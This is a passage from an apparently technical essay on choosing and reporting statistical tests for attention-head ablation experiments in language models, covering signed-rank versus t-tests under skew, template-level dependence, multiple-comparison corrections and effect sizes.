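In *Better than Average*, Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021) object to comparing systems by their averages, because an average doesn't depend on how the scores pair up. If five prompts have gaps of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 before an intervention and 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1 after it, the mean shift is zero even though four of the five gaps rose. Peyrard and colleagues would count the wins, which here are the prompts whose gap rose. When they re-evaluated 296 real comparisons of language systems, the mean, the median and a method based on wins gave different answers about which system was best in about 30% of them.

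They connect counting wins with the sign test, which they prefer to the signed-rank test, citing a 2018 finding that the signed-rank test does not always account properly for pairing. They also argue that it would be strange for the better system to lose on most items. That is reasonable when comparing translation systems, but less so when testing an intervention. An attention head may matter a great deal for a few prompts and hardly at all for the others, and a test that counts only the direction of each change could miss its effect.

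In *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, Urbano (2026) criticizes the use of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test in information retrieval, the study of search systems. About 65% of papers in the field use the t-test and 25% use the Wilcoxon test. Researchers often switch to Wilcoxon because their scores aren't normally distributed. Urbano argues that this is only a mild problem for the t-test, whereas the signed-rank test can be badly wrong about the mean when the differences are skewed.

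The evidence comes from simulations in which the true mean difference was zero, with 100,000 samples per setting. A correct test at the 5% level should reject in 5% of them:

| Skewness of differences | Number of pairs | Paired t-test | Signed-rank test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 5.1% | 15.6% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.4% | 9.2% |
| 1 | 500 | 5.1% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 50 | 7.5% | 31.6% |
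| 3 | 500 | 5.4% | 99.2% |

The signed-rank test gets worse with more data because it becomes better at detecting the asymmetry. Urbano chose the levels of skewness from 53,703 real pairs of search systems, about half of which had a skewness of at least 0.5 and about a quarter at least 1. Heavy tails without skew did not cause this problem for either test at 50 pairs or more. The t-test also did poorly with only five pairs and a skewness of 5, rejecting the null hypothesis 18.9% of the time.

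The argument is older than this paper. Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, compared several tests using over 500 million p-values. Urbano, Corsi and Hanjalic (2021), in *How do Metric Score Distributions affect the Type I Error Rate*, suggested that skewness might explain why the Wilcoxon test and the t-test disagree. By contrast, Parapar, Losada and Barreiro (2021), in *Testing the Tests*, used simulated rankings and favoured the Wilcoxon test. Urbano's explanation is that Parapar and colleagues generated both systems' results independently from the same model. This made the two labels interchangeable, which guarantees symmetric differences, so the simulation could not reveal the problem.

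That explanation is convincing, and it also shows when the signed-rank test is safe. If two wordings of a prompt are interchangeable, the shifts between them should be roughly symmetric, since either could count as "before". Ablating a head and leaving it intact are not interchangeable, so the shifts need not be symmetric. Suppose ablation raises the logit gap by 0.1 on 90% of prompts and lowers it by 0.9 on the rest. The mean shift is zero, but with enough prompts both the sign test and the signed-rank test will reject the null hypothesis.

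That rejection is a false positive if the question is whether the average gap changed, but correct if the question is whether most prompts moved the same way. For logit gaps, the better default seems to be reporting the mean shift with a t-test or bootstrap interval, along with the shares of prompts whose gaps rose and fell. The signed-rank test is a reasonable addition when a plot of the shifts looks symmetric. Urbano doesn't recommend the t-test for everything, and notes that permutation and bootstrap tests have done well on similar data but haven't been tried on the same range of skewed distributions.

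### Matching the test to the design

In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) insert the names of politicians, countries and companies into otherwise identical sentences and measure how a model's judgement changes. They use the signed-rank test for paired comparisons, such as English against Chinese prompts or prompts with and without worked examples. They use the Mann-Whitney test for unpaired comparisons, such as male against female politicians.

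Their choice of the Mann-Whitney test for comparing base models with instruction-tuned versions is doubtful, because both versions score the same names. If the comparison is name by name, the data are paired, and an unpaired test like this one will probably be too cautious.

The framework uses rank-based tests because bias scores are often skewed or heavy-tailed. According to Urbano's results, heavy tails are harmless here, but skew is a reason to avoid the signed-rank test. The framework also expresses each score relative to the average over all names in the same sentence, so the scores for the full set of names average zero under every condition, as do the paired differences. A signed-rank test on the full set could therefore reject the null hypothesis only because of asymmetry. Testing a subgroup, such as left-wing politicians, avoids this problem.

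The researchers' handling of sample size is a good example to follow. Their audit produced about 1.9 billion scores, but they averaged these to one value per name before testing. That left at most 984 politicians, 228 countries and 1,200 companies as independent observations.

### Prompts built from shared templates

Pairing deals with the dependence between a prompt's two measurements. It does nothing about dependence between prompts, a problem Yeh named in 2000 and left open. Many experiments fill a few sentence templates with different names, and prompts from the same template tend to shift by similar amounts. With k prompts per template and a correlation of c between shifts from the same template,

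variance of mean shift = usual variance × (1 + (k − 1) × c)

For 10 templates with 20 prompts each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8. The 200 prompts give about as much information as 42 independent ones, and a test that treats them all as independent will find an effect about 37% of the time when there is none. As with rewordings of one question, the simplest solution is to average within each template first, which leaves ten values to test. Alternatively, a bootstrap can resample whole templates. Writing more templates helps far more than adding names to the existing ones.

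In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) show how much the choice of unit of analysis can change a conclusion. They compared 15 models on the MMLU test, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated each combination of question and wording as a separate observation, paired t-tests clearly separated the models. When they averaged within subjects and used the 57 subjects as units, the models' possible ranks overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth.

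The two analyses gave the same average differences between models but different standard errors. The first applies to those particular questions and wordings, while the second supports conclusions about new subjects. A researcher who wants to generalize to John-and-Mary sentences therefore needs to treat templates as the units. If the templates have very different numbers of prompts, a mixed-effects model, which estimates variation between and within templates together, can replace simple averaging.

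Gong and colleagues used a single template for their main experiment, so their 384 observations cover different names and places but only one sentence form. They checked two other templates and found that their method ranked the backup heads nearly as well. They also tested whether their scores predicted which heads compensate when others are removed, using four sets of removed heads and three templates for each. The average rank correlations for the four sets were 0.030, 0.193, 0.204 and 0.066. The overall average was 0.123, with a 95% interval of 0.047 to 0.201 from resampling the sets and then the templates within them.

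That is the right structure, but a bootstrap with only four groups tends to produce intervals that are too narrow. A t-interval from the four averages runs from about −0.02 to 0.26. The evidence that the scores work across mechanisms is therefore weaker than the published interval suggests.

### Many layers and heads

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If a researcher ablates each one and tests every shift at the 5% level, about seven will look significant even if none has an effect. Ferro and Sanderson (2024), in *Uncontextualized significance considered dangerous*, concluded that correcting for multiple tests is critical in information retrieval, and that its experiments probably contain substantial numbers of false positives. A sweep over every layer and token position has the same problem on a larger scale.

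The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 ÷ 144, or about 0.00035. Holm's method, which Neuhof and Benjamini use, is at least as sensitive. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 144, the next with 0.05 ÷ 143 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Both methods limit the chance of any false positives. In an exploratory search, researchers may prefer the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported heads.

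These thresholds set a minimum number of prompts. A sign test or signed-rank test on 12 prompts can't give a p-value below 0.00049, so no head could pass the Bonferroni threshold. To pass, a head needs at least 13 prompts with non-zero shifts, all in the same direction.

A permutation test can also account for heads that behave alike. In each repetition, the program reverses the signs of the differences for a random set of prompts, using the same set for every head, and records the largest t-value among all 144 heads. A head passes if its real t-value exceeds 95% of these maximums. If the prompts come from templates, the program should reverse the signs for all prompts from the same template together.

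Urbano points out that no correction can fix a test that was wrong to begin with. A correction also does not replace measuring the selected heads' effects on new prompts.

### Effect sizes

A p-value depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data. Zhu, Mak and colleagues point out that almost any difference between two systems becomes significant in a large enough sample, and they recommend also reporting an effect size, the sample size and the test's power (its chance of detecting a real effect).

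Cohen's d, the most common standardized effect size, divides a difference in means by a standard deviation. For paired data, this can be the standard deviation of the shifts or the pooled standard deviation of the gaps, and the results can differ greatly. In the six-pair example, using the shifts gives 0.55 ÷ 0.187, or 2.9, which is a very large effect by the usual conventions. Using the gaps gives 0.55 ÷ 3.84, or 0.14, which is negligible.

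Both are correct. The first measures how consistent the shift is, and the second measures how large it is compared with the differences between prompts. If a paper reports d without naming the denominator, readers cannot tell which one was used. The mean shift in logits avoids this ambiguity and converts directly into odds. Here the mean shift of 0.55 multiplies the odds of the target against the competitor by 1.7.

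The estimate that matches the signed-rank test is the Hodges-Lehmann estimator, which is the median of the averages of all pairs of shifts. It is also 0.55 here, because the shifts are symmetric around their mean. A clear difference between this estimate and the mean suggests that the shifts are skewed.

Researchers can also test whether an effect exceeds the smallest size that matters to them. Neuhof and Benjamini give the example of treating models as equivalent if their accuracies are within two percentage points of each other. For a logit gap, a margin of 0.1 would exclude changes of less than about 10% in the odds. Researchers should set the margin before seeing the results or choose it using separate data.

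### Choosing a test and reporting it

| Question | Test | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the average logit gap or log-rank gap shift? | Paired t-test, or a paired permutation test | Mean shift with a paired bootstrap interval |
| Did most prompts move the same way? | Sign test | Shares that rose, fell and stayed the same |
| Did a typical prompt shift, if the shifts look symmetric? | Signed-rank test | Hodges-Lehmann estimate and number of zeros |
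| Did the preferred candidate change? | McNemar's test | Number of changes in each direction |
| Did the shift differ between two separate sets of prompts? | Mann-Whitney test on the shifts | Probability that a shift from one set exceeds one from the other |

If several prompts share a template, the shifts need averaging within templates before any of these tests. If the experiment covers many heads or layers, the p-values need a correction. A report of an ablation might then read as follows, with invented figures:

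> Ablating the head lowered the logit gap by 0.42 on average, 0.37 more than matched random ablations did (95% interval 0.26 to 0.48, from resampling 24 templates of 20 prompts each). A paired t-test on template averages gave t(23) = 6.6, with p < 0.001 after Holm correction across 144 heads. The preference changed from target to competitor on 31 prompts and from competitor to target on 4.
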